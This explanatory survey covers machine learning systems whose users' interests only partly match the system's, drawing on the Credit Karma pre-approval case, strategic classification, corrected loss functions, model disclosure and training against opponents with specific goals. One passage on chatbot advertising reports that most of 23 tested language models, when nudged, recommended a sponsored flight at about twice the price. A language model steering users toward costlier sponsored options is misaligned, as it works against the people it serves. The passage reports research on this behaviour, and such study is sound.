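# Learning from and predicting for users whose interests only partly align with the system's

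## What does it mean for users and a learning system to be partly aligned?

A learning system is a program that finds regularities in past data and uses them to predict new cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or which song a listener will play to the end. The textbook theory of machine learning assumes that cases don't react to being predicted, which is true of the weather but not of people, who have a stake in the prediction, often know roughly what goes into it, and change what they do or disclose. A strategic user is a person who acts in this way to get the outcome they want from a system, and not simply to make it fail, giving up effort, money or something else they value to do so. Such a user is rarely a pure opponent or a pure partner of the system. User and system are partly aligned when they agree on the ranking of some outcomes and disagree on others.

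Credit Karma, an American company, lets people monitor their credit scores and recommends credit cards and other financial products to them. In American Banker's *Credit Karma fined $3 million for falsely advertising credit card pre-approvals*, a spokeswoman said that the company uses machine learning to choose which products to show, and that this helps people find the ones they are likely to get. Up to this point, the user's and the company's interests coincide, because both want the user to find a card.

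Credit Karma's interests only partly matched those of its users. The US Federal Trade Commission (2022) alleged that between February 2018 and April 2021 the company told many users that they were "pre-approved" for a card or had "90% odds" of approval, when for many of these offers the lender turned down almost a third of those who applied. Rejected applicants had wasted their time, and in many instances the lender's check had also lowered their credit score. The company had found in its own experiments that the word "preapproved" drew more clicks than a promise of "excellent" odds. It accepted an order to pay $3 million and to stop making such claims. User and company wanted the same thing when an application was likely to succeed, but when it was likely to fail, the company still gained something from the click while the user was likely to be worse off.

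This service involves two kinds of prediction. The lender predicts whether the user will repay and decides accordingly, while Credit Karma makes a prediction for the user, who consults it to decide where to apply. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) made this distinction in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. Loans, hiring and university admissions involve predictions about users, where the system's goal is to be correct and the applicant's is to be accepted. Recommendations, search and advice are predictions for users, and a correct answer is usually the goal of both sides. The difference affects how open a system should be about its model. A search engine whose users want accuracy benefits from explaining its model, because the explanation helps them use it well. A lender that publishes its formula may help applicants game it by changing their data in ways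 that improve the prediction but not the true outcome.

The distinction between predictions about users and predictions for users is useful, but it does not determine whether users' interests match the system's. A creditworthy applicant wants a correct prediction about herself as much as the bank does, and at Credit Karma the prediction that went wrong was one made for users.

### The basic terms

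A morning commute illustrates most of the vocabulary. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes for someone. If a commuter cares only about time, a 30-minute drive has higher utility for her than a 40-minute one. Many papers use losses instead, where lower is better. Her best response is the action that gives her the highest utility, given what everyone else does, so if most drivers take the bridge, hers may be the tunnel. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Traffic is in equilibrium when the bridge and tunnel take equally long, because no driver would save time by switching. In a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a choice first and the other responds to it. For example, the city announces a bridge toll, and drivers then pick their routes. The city should set the toll based on how it expects drivers to respond, not on traffic counts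 from before the toll.

Regret and calibration both measure performance. Regret compares a learner's results over many rounds with those of the best single fixed choice. If the commuter spent 6,400 minutes driving over 200 mornings of trying different routes, and the best single route, the tunnel, would have taken 6,000, her regret is 400 minutes, or two minutes a day. Predictions are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A navigation app that gives a 90% chance of arriving by nine is calibrated at that value if its users arrive on time on 90% of those mornings. Credit Karma's "90% odds" were not calibrated for the offers in the complaint, where little more than two thirds of applicants succeeded.

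Whether a Stackelberg game is the right model depends on what the responding party can see. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, pointed out that e-mail providers do not publish full documentation of their spam filters, so a model in which the spammer studies the finished filter before acting is usually too pessimistic. The paper instead models both sides as choosing at the same time. But such a game may have several equilibria, and if each side plays its part of a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

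### Between pure conflict and common interest

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "mixed-motive" for games that fall between zero-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and common-interest games such as two people carrying a sofa upstairs, where both succeed or fail together. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes his explanation that the term refers to a "mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition". *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) calls preferences partially aligned when they are neither fully aligned nor completely opposite. Under its test, a player needs the other's cooperation if the best outcome they can reach with the other's help is better than the best they can guarantee alone. A loan applicant without savings, for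 example, clearly needs the lender's cooperation.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) considers the simplest case, in which two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining. Counting possible games doesn't show how often each occurs in practice, and the paper presents the view that pure conflict is also rare in practice only as a belief. By a rough keyword count, around 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. Machine learning researchers probably study conflict more because in a two-player zero-sum game one can efficiently compute a strategy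 with a guaranteed result against any opponent.

A fraudster who phishes for account details wants profit, which, as Brückner and colleagues observed, is not the exact reverse of the e-mail provider's wish to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail. They therefore call it "overly pessimistic" to assume that an opponent wants to do the greatest possible damage. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how this assumption affects accuracy. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, to withstand small alterations designed to cause an error of any kind. It classified 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.1% for the same type of classifier with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.5% against an adversary trying to cause any error, but averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from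 only one particular mistake per category. The training thus reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 13 points, partly to guard against attacks that an opponent with specific interests has no reason to make.

### A goal gap of 0.1

In the simplest example of partial alignment, the system and the user both care about a single number, such as a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the system's ideal value is 0.5 and the user's is 0.6. The distance between these ideals is the goal gap, b, which is 0.1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen value and its own ideal, so large misses matter disproportionately more than small ones.

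| Value chosen | System's loss | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 helps both parties, reducing the system's loss by 0.04 and the user's by 0.08. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the user's loss by another 0.01 but raises the system's by the same amount. Both want to move up from any point below 0.5 and down from any point above 0.6, so they disagree about direction only between the system's ideal of 0.5 and the user's ideal of 0.6.

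User and system can also disagree about values outside the strip. If the only choice is between 0.3 and 0.8, both well outside it, the system prefers 0.3 and the user prefers 0.8. Because each party judges a value by its squared distance from its own ideal, it prefers the higher of two values exactly when their midpoint lies below that ideal. User and system therefore disagree about a pair of values when the midpoint falls between 0.5 and 0.6. For two values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 0.18, so they agree on 82% of comparisons. If the user's ideal is 0.8, which makes the goal gap 0.3, agreement drops to 58%.

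Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, apply the same construction to loan scoring. Their system fits a formula to the income and credit score of three applicants, and the best fit gives each input a weight of 1/3. The user wants more generous scores and prefers a weight of 13/30 on each, which is 0.1 more.

### Four forms of partial alignment

In the loan-scoring case, the gap between the ideal outcomes is fixed. Aryal and colleagues assume that the user's ideal equals the system's ideal plus a constant, whatever the data. A user whose accurate score is low wants the same increase as one whose accurate score is high. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, and economists have long used it in models of communication. It is still a simplification, because an applicant just below the cutoff has far more to gain from an extra 0.1 than one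 safely above it.

In other settings, some users share the system's aim and others do not. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that this is true of the standard model of loan and hiring decisions. All applicants want a yes, so accurate decisions help the qualified ones, while the unqualified ones work against accuracy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a similar split among users of a recommender system that profits from the time people spend on it. One group is best off with the item that also suits the algorithm, while the other would get more out of a different item, such as calm music to play at work. The fully aligned group shapes what the algorithm recommends by default, which leaves the other group worse off by making it harder for them to show that they are different.

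A user may also share the system's aim entirely and still push it toward a wrong answer, because she is mistaken about her own case. For example, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis may wrongly believe that she has an allergy and describe her symptoms to fit. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's model, each user has a noisy guess of the right answer about herself and alters her data until the system's answer matches the guess, as long as the alteration is not too burdensome. These alterations can still be useful, because the system has a lot of information about past users in general, while the new user has a little about herself in particular. Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some classifier does at least as well on the data that users have altered as the best classifier does on unaltered data. This definition depends on results rather than intentions, so well-meaning users with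 poor self-knowledge can fail to meet it.

Finally, a user may deal with several systems that each diverge from the user's interests in a different way. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical models from rival drug makers. Each model is biased toward its own maker's products, but the biases cancel when averaged over all the makers.

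### Whose goals diverge?

The mathematics allows either the user or the system to be the one that deviates, though much of the literature assumes it is the user, typically an applicant who games a bank. Aryal and colleagues remark in a footnote that their equilibrium depends only on the gap between the two ideals, so it applies equally to a learner with a bias of its own. In the example above, 0.6 could just as well be the honest value, and the system the party that wants to shade it down to 0.5. Deciding who is at fault requires knowing which value is right, and the two loss functions do not contain that information.

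Advertising in chatbots has made conflicts of interest on the system's side easy to find. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The ads may appear below responses for eligible users of the Free and Go plans, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that the major platforms have been cautious, using clearly labelled ad units. An ad below the answer need not change the answer, whereas a recommendation that favours a sponsor does.

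Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined how language models handle such conflicts between the user's benefit and the company's revenue. Of 23 leading models, a majority recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the experimenters gently nudged them towards it. The experiment shows what models will do when instructed, not what any company has instructed them to do. *Just Ask for a Table*, which revisits the experiment, also tested four prompts that users could write to defend themselves. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. That such a prompt works so well suggests that the models were not completely opposed to the user's interests.

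### How the field came together

The worry that people react to predictions is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a history and survey, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with authority changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true, provided the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Economists have also studied communication between parties whose goals differ. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message, and finds that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range containing the truth.

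Machine learning research on users with conflicting interests began with spammers and intruders, whom early models treated as zero-sum opponents. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) gave the learner and the sender of e-mail separate cost functions, each "not necessarily antagonistic" to the other. Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of their theorem on when such a game has a single equilibrium, and the three published a revised theorem in the 2012 paper. Brückner and Scheffer had also developed a Stackelberg version in 2011.

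*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the problem from criminals to ordinary people. Its opening example is the number of books in the parental home, which correlates with success at school. If an admissions office relied on that number, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper models classification as a Stackelberg game in which the system publishes its rule and the applicants respond. It also argues that zero-sum models do not fit, because both sides win when a good college admits a good student.

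Performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they predict, followed four years later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) includes strategic classification as a special case, but it also covers cases where nobody games the model. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of a driving route that stops being the fastest once enough people follow the advice to take it.

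For some time, the economics of communication stayed largely separate from this work. Aryal and colleagues (2026) connect the two by treating a whole training dataset as the user's message. The learner cannot verify the dataset and must decide how to interpret it, knowing that the user wants a different model.

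## How should a classifier be trained when users change their data to get the outcome they want?

A classifier labels each case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). In strategic classification, the system publishes its classifier h, and each user may then change her data from x to some x′ before the system classifies her. The change has a cost c(x, x′), and she picks the x′ that maximises h(x′) − c(x, x′). A switch from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to her, so she changes her data if and only if she can get that switch at a cost below 2. The system's goal is for h(x′) to match her true label y, such as whether she will repay a loan. The model treats y as fixed, so it does not cover efforts that make her more likely to repay.

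In the opening example of Hardt and colleagues, a school looks at the number of books in a child's home. Suppose each book costs a family 0.04 on the same scale, so that 50 books cost 2, the full value of a place. If the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, it should require 150. A family with 101 books can buy 49 more for 1.96, which is less than the place is worth. A family with 100 would need 50 more, so it would gain nothing by buying them and doesn't try.

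Hardt and colleagues prove that this approach works whenever costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is a value attached to the end point minus a value attached to the starting point, or zero if the result is negative. Users can then move between points of equal value at no cost, so the system can use a simple threshold on that value without losing accuracy. The algorithm tries each candidate threshold from the training examples, counts the errors that would remain after everyone within reach has moved, and keeps the best. It runs fast even when ordinary learning algorithms cannot find the true rule efficiently, because the fine distinctions in any rule disappear once users move.

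For general costs of changing data, getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP, even if the system knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast algorithm can always find even a local optimum.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses ten times as much by removing a link or a phone number, which defeats the purpose of the message, as by adding words. They then simulated the spammers' responses using different losses from those the algorithm assumed, since a real system would estimate these losses somewhat wrongly. The algorithm still beat a standard linear classifier, even when spammers changed their messages only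 a little.

### Users who want different labels

Every user in this model wants the label +1. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead let each user have her own preferred label z, and she changes her data if doing so gets her z at a cost of at most 2.

| Label the user wants | Kind of user |
|---|---|
| z = +1 for everyone | Loan applicants (the standard model) |
| z = −y | An adversary, who wants the system to be wrong |
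| z = y | An aligned user, who wants the system to be right |
| z = y, except that it is −y at rate q | A user who wants the right answer but misjudges her own case at rate q |

The last row covers the range between the two above it, from a user who is fully aligned at q = 0 to one who acts exactly like an adversary at q = 1, although she means well.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's definition of aligned incentives requires that users' changes to their data not raise the lowest error a classifier can reach. They work out when users with noisy guesses about their own labels meet this definition. A user close enough to the boundary gets whichever label she believes is hers, so the system is wrong about her whenever she is, which happens at rate q. A user further away cannot change the classifier's decision. The total error is therefore the share of users who are too far away and misclassified, plus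 q times the share who are close enough.

In an example with synthetic data, half the users lie far from the boundary, where the best straight line misclassifies 5% of them. The other half form two overlapping groups close to the boundary, where the same line misclassifies about a third. The overall error is about 19% if nobody moves. If users move, it is roughly 2.5% + q/2, where q is the error rate of users' own guesses, so moving lowers the error as long as q is below about a third. Users' private knowledge helps because it is available where the classifier is weakest. But when q is below 5%, users would do better to ignore the system and trust their own guess, even though incentives are aligned by the definition.

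The definition also leaves out what users spend to change their data. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) note in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that if the classifier is linear and the cost of a change is the distance moved, the system can recover all its accuracy by making the threshold stricter by the distance users are willing to move. Suppose the right cutoff is 0 and acceptance is worth 2 to each applicant, so the system raises the cutoff to 2. A qualified applicant at 0.5 must then spend 1.5 to be accepted, while an unqualified one at −0.5 would need to spend 2.5 and gives up. The decisions are as accurate as if nobody could move, so this ordinary lending problem counts as incentive-aligned, with a tie, even though the qualified applicant has spent three quarters of what acceptance is worth to her.

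Social burden, a separate measure used in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), can capture this loss. It is the average cost that truly qualified users would have to bear to be sure of a positive prediction. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) proposes a different definition of aligned incentives, based on the classifier an institution would choose if it wrongly assumed that users won't change their data and the one it chooses when it anticipates those changes. The paper cites a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues that strategic classification harms users when they all want a positive prediction and the features have no causal effect on the outcome, as with unread books.

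### Why ordinary training fails

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, the score w·x, and accepts if it is positive. Several lines may separate the training examples equally well, and a common choice is the one with the largest margin, the distance from the line to the nearest example, because such lines tend to do better on new cases. The usual loss for finding one is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), where y is 1 for examples that should be accepted and −1 for the rest. The loss is zero when y w·x is at least 1, meaning the example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows linearly as y w·x falls below 1.

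Levanon and Rosenfeld show a problem with predicting how each user would change their data and then applying the hinge loss to the changed data. Larger changes are harder for users, so anyone who moves stops exactly on the classifier's boundary, with a score and margin of 0. Every classifier that induces even one user to move therefore has a margin of 0, and the margin no longer helps to choose between them.

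It also makes training difficult. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. As Hikri and Rosenfeld explain, when the boundary shifts slightly, the users who have moved to it shift too, so each still has a score of 0 and a loss of 1, and the algorithm learns nothing from them.

The remedy is to measure from where users started. A user can travel at most 2 units towards the label she wants, and each unit changes her score by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. She therefore ends up with the label given by the sign of w·x + 2z‖w‖, and the system is right about her when

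y(w·x + 2z‖w‖) > 0.

This condition no longer mentions the moved data. Putting the adjusted score into the hinge loss gives the corrected loss, which Levanon and Rosenfeld call the strategic hinge:

max(0, 1 − y w·x − 2zy‖w‖).

The last term lowers the loss when the user wants her true label (zy = 1) and raises it when she wants the opposite label (zy = −1).

Suppose there is one feature with weight w = 1, and a user starts at x = −1, on the reject side.

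| User at x = −1 | Hinge, ignoring movement | Hinge on moved data | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1, wants +1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y = +1, wants −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y = −1, wants +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows compare an aligned user and an adversary with the same true label. The aligned user will cross the boundary on her own, so the system has nothing to fix. The adversary would have to start at x = 3 for her loss to be zero, because she can move 2 units back toward the boundary.

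The first and third rows describe lending, where everyone wants +1. The qualified applicant has a loss of 0 because their move corrects the classifier's mistake, and the unqualified applicant has a loss of 2 because their move creates one. The ordinary hinge loss gives the reverse. A lender can cancel the effect of these moves by subtracting 2 from everyone's score, which is the stricter threshold again. When users want different labels, no single shift of the threshold works for all of them, so the corrected loss does more than change the cutoff.

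Aligned users make the system more accurate, but correcting the loss for their behavior can make it harder to train. Ordinary hinge loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution. The corrected loss stays convex when users are adversarial, because the correction adds 2‖w‖. For aligned users it subtracts 2‖w‖ instead, so the loss can have several low points and training may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

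The derivation also needs a straight boundary, so that everyone who wants the same label moves in the same direction. With a curved boundary, some rules become impossible to implement. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that a single accepted point lets in everyone who can reach it, so the accepted group is at least as large as a ball whose radius is the distance users will travel. A neural network can normally approximate any boundary, but not once users respond to the classifier. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, treat the user's response as a search for the easiest change that gets her accepted, and compute how that change varies with the classifier's weights. Training with this information improved accuracy on the data users had changed, for several common datasets.

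### Tests on synthetic users and coat shoppers

Levanon and Rosenfeld first compared the corrected loss with the hinge loss on moved data, using synthetic data with aligned users, adversaries, and users who all wanted +1. On easy problems, both methods reached roughly the best possible accuracy when trained on all the examples, but the corrected loss needed fewer of them. On a hard problem, the hinge loss on moved data never reached that accuracy. It also did poorly on its own training examples, so the cause was poor optimisation rather than overfitting.

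Their theory also implies that less data is needed when users' interests align with the system's. One term in their bound on the error grows with r − 2 + 4q for users with noisy guesses, where r is the length of the largest feature vector. The corresponding quantity is r for ordinary data and r + 2 for users who all want +1. The bound is therefore tighter than the ordinary one whenever users' guesses are right more than half the time (q < 1/2).

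The second test used a dataset of 290 users and 300 coats, in which each user had rated 40 of the coats. The system had to predict whether a user would like a coat. Each simulated user remembered some coats and adjusted her profile so that the system would correctly predict whether she liked them, without straying too far from her original profile. Training with the corrected loss beat standard hinge training by 5.7 percentage points when users remembered 12 coats. Doubling that number to 24 raised the advantage only to 6.4 points.

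Those figures are for users who adjusted their profiles by minimising squared error, the method the system had assumed. Users who minimised a different loss gained 3.8 points at 12 coats and little more beyond that. Real shoppers are unlikely to solve a least-squares problem before filling in a profile, and the accuracy figures do not account for the effort of doing so. The experiment is better evidence that a little personal history helps the system a lot than that people would supply it in this form.

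### Should the system publish its model?

A system benefits from openness when its incentives align with its users', as with the search engine that explains its model. In the coat experiment, the system would even have benefited from telling users which loss it was assuming.

The case for openness is less obvious when every user wants to be classified +1. Hardt and colleagues observe that secrecy is hard to maintain, because details leak and outsiders can infer a good deal from past decisions. A stricter threshold also works badly if it is secret. If the school requires 150 books but tells no one, a family with 120 won't know to buy 30 more, and the school will reject a child it wanted.

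The effect of hiding a classifier depends largely on how users respond when they can't see it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that applicants arrive one after another and respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, much as students look up last year's cutoff. Hiding the current classifier can then multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. The multiplying factors include 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old classifiers, and the number of different starting points from which applicants can arrive at the same data. At γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

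Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that users are cautious, and find that partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or secrecy. In their model, the system publishes a set of possible classifiers that must include the real one, and users change their data only if the change gets them accepted under every classifier in the set. In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. An applicant who is good at only one has to prepare for the other as well, and may decide it isn't worth it, while an applicant who is good at both needs no preparation.

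On synthetic data that no single straight line could separate, a classifier trained without accounting for users' responses was 62.9% accurate once they responded. Training with the strategic hinge and full disclosure raised this to 88.4%. Publishing two possible classifiers gave 94.5%, and three gave 99.2%, because the set of lines works like a bent boundary. A little ambiguity also helped qualified users on other synthetic data, where their burden fell at first as the system added possible classifiers, then rose moderately.

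These two results conflict less than they appear to. Cautious users who know nothing about the model leave their data alone, while users who guess how it works change their data in ways its designers didn't plan for. Designers who intend to hide a model need evidence about which kind of users they have.

### How many examples does the system need?

Users can also differ in which label they want and how strongly they want it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Covid testing early in the pandemic. People who could work from home and had paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred not to, for fear of losing pay. The paper gives each user a number r, which is positive if she wants +1, negative if she wants −1, and further from zero the more she cares. She changes her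 data if she gains more from the resulting label than she loses by making the change.

To find out how many examples a learner needs, Sundaram and colleagues adapt the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points but cannot produce every labelling of any four, so its VC dimension is 3. The strategic VC dimension is defined in the same way, but uses the labels that users receive after changing their data. If it is d, a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/g² is enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within g of the best in the family.

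For linear classifiers with n features, the strategic VC dimension is at most n + 1 if a given change is equally hard for everyone. This is also the ordinary VC dimension, so users' differing preferences don't increase the number of examples needed. But Sundaram and colleagues construct other families of classifiers with an ordinary VC dimension of 1 and an arbitrarily large strategic VC dimension.

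Learning is harder still when users have different cost functions. The strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers can then be infinite with only two features, even if every user wants to be labelled +1. The proof takes any number of users and places one point on a circle for each possible way of labelling them. It sets the costs so that each user can reach only the points whose labelling accepts her and the area between those points. A line that separates one point from the rest therefore accepts exactly the users that point's labelling accepts, so lines can produce every labelling. As a result, no finite number of examples is enough for every possible population.

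The construction needs users with a great many options. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that if every user wants the label +1 and can switch to at most k alternatives, every family of classifiers that is learnable from ordinary data remains learnable from strategic users. The strategic VC dimension is at most about log k times the ordinary one, so going from 10 alternatives to 100 roughly doubles the bound on the number of examples needed.

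Even with enough examples, a good classifier can be hard to compute. Sundaram and colleagues consider data that some linear classifier can label perfectly after users have moved, where the cost of a given move is the same for everyone. Such a classifier can be found quickly if every user whose true label is −1 wants +1 at least as strongly as any user whose true label is +1. This condition holds for adversaries and for loan applicants who all want approval equally, but not for aligned users, because those with true label −1 want −1. For arbitrary preferences, finding the classifier is NP-hard, and the obstacle is again the length of w, which makes the problem non-convex.

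*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) points out that Sundaram and colleagues also assume that the training data record each user's r. Levanon and Rosenfeld likewise assume that the system has collected z along with the true labels. A lender can safely assume that applicants want the loan, but a clinic deciding whom to test for Covid would have had to ask people whether they wanted the test.

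## How much must the system know about what users want and how they respond?

A classifier built for strategic users depends on guesses about which label each user wants and how hard it is for her to change her data. A lender knows what its applicants want, but rarely how hard it is for them to look creditworthy. An online marketplace that checks product pictures may know neither what its sellers want nor how much they will do to get it. It can prepare for the worst that users might do, but this gives up accuracy to guard against users who may not exist. It can instead commit to its best guess, but the classifier can then fail badly if the guess is slightly off.

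### Preparing for some goals but not all

Adversarial training assumes an opponent who gains from any mistake. For each training picture, it searches for the small alteration that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to label the altered picture correctly. This method lowered the accuracy of Ehrenberg and colleagues' image classifier on unaltered pictures by about 13 points.

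Their alternative, strategic training, describes an opponent's goals by a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the classifier might give. An entry is 1 if the opponent gains from that mistake and 0 if not. A seller wants a cheap handbag to pass for an expensive one but not the reverse, so only half of the possible mistakes get a 1. The designer chooses a set U of such tables and looks for the classifier f that minimises

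max over u in U of E[ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u))],

where ℓ counts errors and δ_u is the small alteration of picture x that best serves an opponent with goals u. If U contains every possible table, this is adversarial training, because the opponent who gains from every mistake is always the most harmful. If U contains only a table of zeros, nobody alters anything and the method reduces to ordinary training.

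The set of possible tables can be very large without making training much slower. With ten labels and one useful mistake per label, it contains 9¹⁰ tables, or about 3.5 billion. But the training algorithm can treat each row separately, so the number of attacks it must compute grows only in proportion to the number of labels.

The adversarially trained classifier averaged 69.9% accuracy against opponents with one useful mistake per label, 58.5% against those with three, and 45.5% against those who benefited from any mistake. Accuracy also depended on which mistakes were useful. Against opponents with only one per label, it ranged from 77.3% down to 59.8%, and the hardest of these opponents reduced accuracy more than some opponents with three did. The hard ones mostly benefited when the classifier confused similar things, such as a dog with a cat, while the easy ones benefited when it mistook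 a dog for a truck.

A designer may therefore benefit from knowing just the type of mistake the opponent wants. Each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 is a kind of animal or vehicle, and the table below shows the results when Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a classifier to guard only against mistaking an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Opponents who want animals and vehicles confused | Opponent who gains from any mistake |
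|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

All these figures come from one type of neural network, ResNet18, and are useful for comparing training methods, not as records for robustness. Strategic training recovered about 5 of the 13 points of accuracy lost on unaltered pictures. It did 6 points better against the opponents it was meant for, but 12 points worse against the opponent who gained from any error. When the designer instead assumed that opponents wanted the system to confuse similar things, the gain against them was only about 3 points, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell slightly. Adversarial attacks mostly cause this kind of confusion anyway, so there was less unnecessary defence to remove.

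When the designer knew exactly which one mistake per label the opponent would benefit from, strategic training beat adversarial training by at least 6 points on average, and by up to 10 against the easiest opponents. To limit the damage from a wrong guess about the opponent's goals, the designer can use randomly drawn goals for part of the training. A correct guess still helped even when 80% of the training used random goals. But against the worst opponent the designer had not planned for, the classifier did worse than an adversarially trained one, even when all the training used random goals. Mixing in random goals worked better when the designer guessed the right type of mistake but got the details wrong. In that case, the classifier's disadvantage against the easiest opponent shrank quickly as the share of random goals grew, and eventually became an advantage.

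The opponents in these experiments are algorithms that search for the most useful alteration. The gains are therefore estimates of how much it would help to know an opponent's goals, but finding out what real sellers or vandals want is a separate task.

### One chance to guess the cost

A lender knows that applicants want loans, but not what it costs them to change the features it sees. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, point out that the usual assumption that these costs are known removes most of the problem, because the system can then make its threshold stricter by just the right amount.

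A small error about how far applicants will move can make a lender's decisions much less accurate. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to every applicant and each unit of change costs 1, so applicants will move up to 2 units. The qualified half start at 0.05 and the unqualified half at −0.05. A threshold of 2 separates them perfectly, since the qualified need to move 1.95 units and the unqualified 2.05. If the lender overestimates the cost by 5%, it will expect applicants to move at most about 1.9 units and set the threshold there. Everyone can then reach it, so the lender wrongly accepts the unqualified half. If it sets the threshold at 2.1 instead, nobody can reach it, and the lender wrongly rejects the qualified half.

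Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this can happen however small the error in the assumed cost. For any two cost functions that weigh the features differently, they construct a population in which each cost function has a perfect linear classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than random guessing under the other.

That population is a worst case, with everyone crowded close to the boundary. The paper also considers a more ordinary one, in which qualified and unqualified applicants form two round, bell-shaped clouds. A wrong cost can still do great harm there if the data have many features, because how far applicants will go depends on the inverse of the cost. If a feature costs 1 per unit to change and the lender is off by 0.001, it misjudges how far applicants will go by about 0.002 units. If the feature costs only 0.01 per unit, the same error shifts the estimate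 from 200 units to about 182. The system therefore most needs accurate costs for the features that are easiest to change. In the paper's numerical illustration, some features are much easier to change than others, and even a minute error in the costs pushes the extra error rate towards one half as the number of features grows.

A system that can deploy one model after another may learn the costs from how users react. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider cases where the system can't deploy repeatedly, such as financial regulation, or where even one bad round does too much harm, such as environmental protection. They propose listing all the cost functions that seem plausible and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result across them.

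To do this, they adapt the corrected loss from the previous section, which added 2‖w‖ to each applicant's score when everyone wanted +1. The new version is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + r‖w‖∗)),

where r is the most that users will spend on changes and ‖w‖∗, the dual norm, is the largest increase in score that one unit of spending can buy. If costs work like ordinary distance but with each feature j stretched by its own factor s_j, then ‖w‖∗ is the square root of the sum of (w_j/s_j)². A feature with weight 1 and factor 0.1 counts as much as one with weight 10 and factor 1. The loss isn't convex, so the paper adds a penalty on the dual norm that makes the problem solvable. After T steps, the training algorithm is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best worst-case result for this penalised problem.

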